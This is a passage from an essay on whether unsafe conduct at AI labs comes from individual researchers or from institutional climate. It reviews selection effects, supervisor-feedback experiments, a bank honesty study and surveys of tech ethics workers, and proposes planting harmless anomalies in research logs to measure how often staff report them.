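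Another problem is that researchers choose their employers, and careful researchers may prefer strict labs. Suppose that careful researchers report 90 per cent of anomalies and careless ones report 40 per cent, wherever they work. At a strict lab, 80 per cent of the staff are careful, and at a lax lab only 20 per cent are. Staff would then report 80 per cent of anomalies at the strict lab and 50 per cent at the lax one. A survey would find a strong link between strict rules and reporting, although the rules changed nobody's behaviour. If a regulator imposed the same rules on the lax lab, reporting there would stay at 50 per cent unless its staff changed.

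Institutions also consist of people, so the two causes are hard to separate. A careful manager who creates a good safety climate appears in the data as a feature of the workplace. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) examines the causes of that climate. *How When and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Felps et al., 2006) discusses how one difficult member can harm cooperation in a whole team. If such a person joins and five colleagues then stop reporting problems, most of the damage will look institutional even though it began with one hire.

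Accidents can also affect climate scores. Most of the studies that Christian and colleagues pooled measured causes and outcomes at about the same time. A crew that has just seen someone get hurt may well rate its managers poorly, even if it thought highly of them the month before.

Researchers also choose which causes to measure, and a cause that few of them have studied will look less important than it is. O'Boyle, Forsyth and O'Boyle (2011) say in *Bad Apples or Bad Barrels* that research on harmful conduct by employees has largely focused on individual traits and perceptions.

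A lab that wants to prevent unsafe conduct needs to know what would happen if it changed a particular rule or hired differently, and how much each change would cost. It doesn't need to divide the blame between people and institutions, because a factor can explain most of the past variation and still be almost impossible to change.

### Experiments on supervisors and bankers

An experiment can separate the effect of an institution from the effect of who works there. If experimenters change how managers behave while the workforce stays the same, a change in hiring can't explain the result.

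In a study published in 2002, the organisational psychologist Dov Zohar had workers describe their recent conversations with their supervisor, then told the supervisor how often safety had come up. Higher managers received the same information and used it to make clear that safety was a priority. Christian and colleagues list the study as covering 33 groups in equipment maintenance. Supervisors who received the feedback talked about safety more often, while those in the control groups didn't change. In the experimental groups, minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and safety climate scores improved.

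Zohar and Polachek (2014) tested a simpler version in a randomised field study. Each supervisor in the experimental group had two individual feedback sessions over 12 weeks, based on what seven to nine workers remembered of their latest conversation with the supervisor. Safety climate, self-reported safe behaviour and independent safety audits all improved in that group. None of these improved in the control group, and safe behaviour got slightly worse.

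These experiments show more convincingly than any of the correlations that managers can change how existing staff behave. The changes were also easy to make, because nobody had to rewrite the rules or replace the supervisors. But the 2014 study measured its results only eight weeks after the feedback ended. A supervisor can also see at once who isn't wearing earplugs, whereas a research manager at an AI lab would find it harder to notice that someone had looked at only half the logs.

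Another experiment tested whether a company's culture can make its staff less honest. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. Half first answered questions about their work at the bank, and the other half answered questions about topics such as leisure. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, with about $20 at stake on each toss. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but a group reporting honestly should win about half its tosses.

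Participants who had just been thinking about the bank reported winning 58.2 per cent of their tosses, compared with 51.6 per cent for those who had answered everyday questions. If people lie only about losing tosses, the first group misreported about 16 per cent of their losses (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.164 ≈ 0.582) and the second about 3 per cent. Luck alone would produce a gap this large only a few times in a hundred. According to the abstract, which Lewis (2014) reprints in *Code of ethics*, no scientific evidence had previously supported the claim that the industry's business culture was to blame for its scandals.

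The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have been equally honest to begin with. But the questions might have reminded people of their bonuses, their colleagues or the public's low opinion of bankers, and the experiment doesn't show which part of working at the bank mattered. It also covered only one bank.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) tried the approach on bank staff in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty. Banking culture may differ between countries, or the first result may have been partly luck. Cohn and colleagues replied that selective participation could have undermined the later study, since many banks had refused to take part and those that agreed may have been more confident in their staff. Research on AI labs would have the same problem, because a lab that lets outsiders test how its staff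 behave is probably not typical.

### Studies of AI company staff

The evidence on AI companies themselves consists mostly of interviews and opinion surveys, such as GovAI's 2023 survey of experts.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethical principles into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded results they could count, and ethical improvements were hard to count, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships the workers relied on, and people who raised problems took a considerable personal risk.

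For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21. They asked about ethical concerns of any kind, so the answers ranged from simple bugs to military uses. Many respondents had noticed a problem but lacked the power to fix it. Insecure jobs and company incentives limited what they could do.

Both studies point towards institutional causes, but relying on interviews makes that finding more likely. People can describe a deadline or an unhelpful manager much more easily than their own carelessness, and someone who sees nothing wrong with her work has few ethical concerns to report. Neither study focused on the labs that build the most capable models, and both are from 2023, before AI agents did much of the research.

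No published study appears to have directly measured how safely frontier lab researchers act, for example by counting the required tests they skip or the anomalies they report. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach comes closest, but the company wrote it itself, and it covers only a few decisions after one set of tests.

A lab could measure conduct with drills, much as companies send employees fake phishing emails to see who clicks. It could introduce a new reporting rule in randomly chosen teams, then plant 100 harmless anomalies in those teams' research logs and 100 in the other teams' logs. If staff reported 70 anomalies under the new rule and 50 without it, luck would be an unlikely explanation, though the lab would need more anomalies if results varied a lot between teams.

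Planted anomalies would waste some of the researchers' time, and people might learn to recognise them. The lab would also have to promise not to punish anyone who missed one, or staff would have a reason to look for planted anomalies and neglect real problems. Drills would be most informative in the last weeks before a launch, when an honest report is most likely to delay it.
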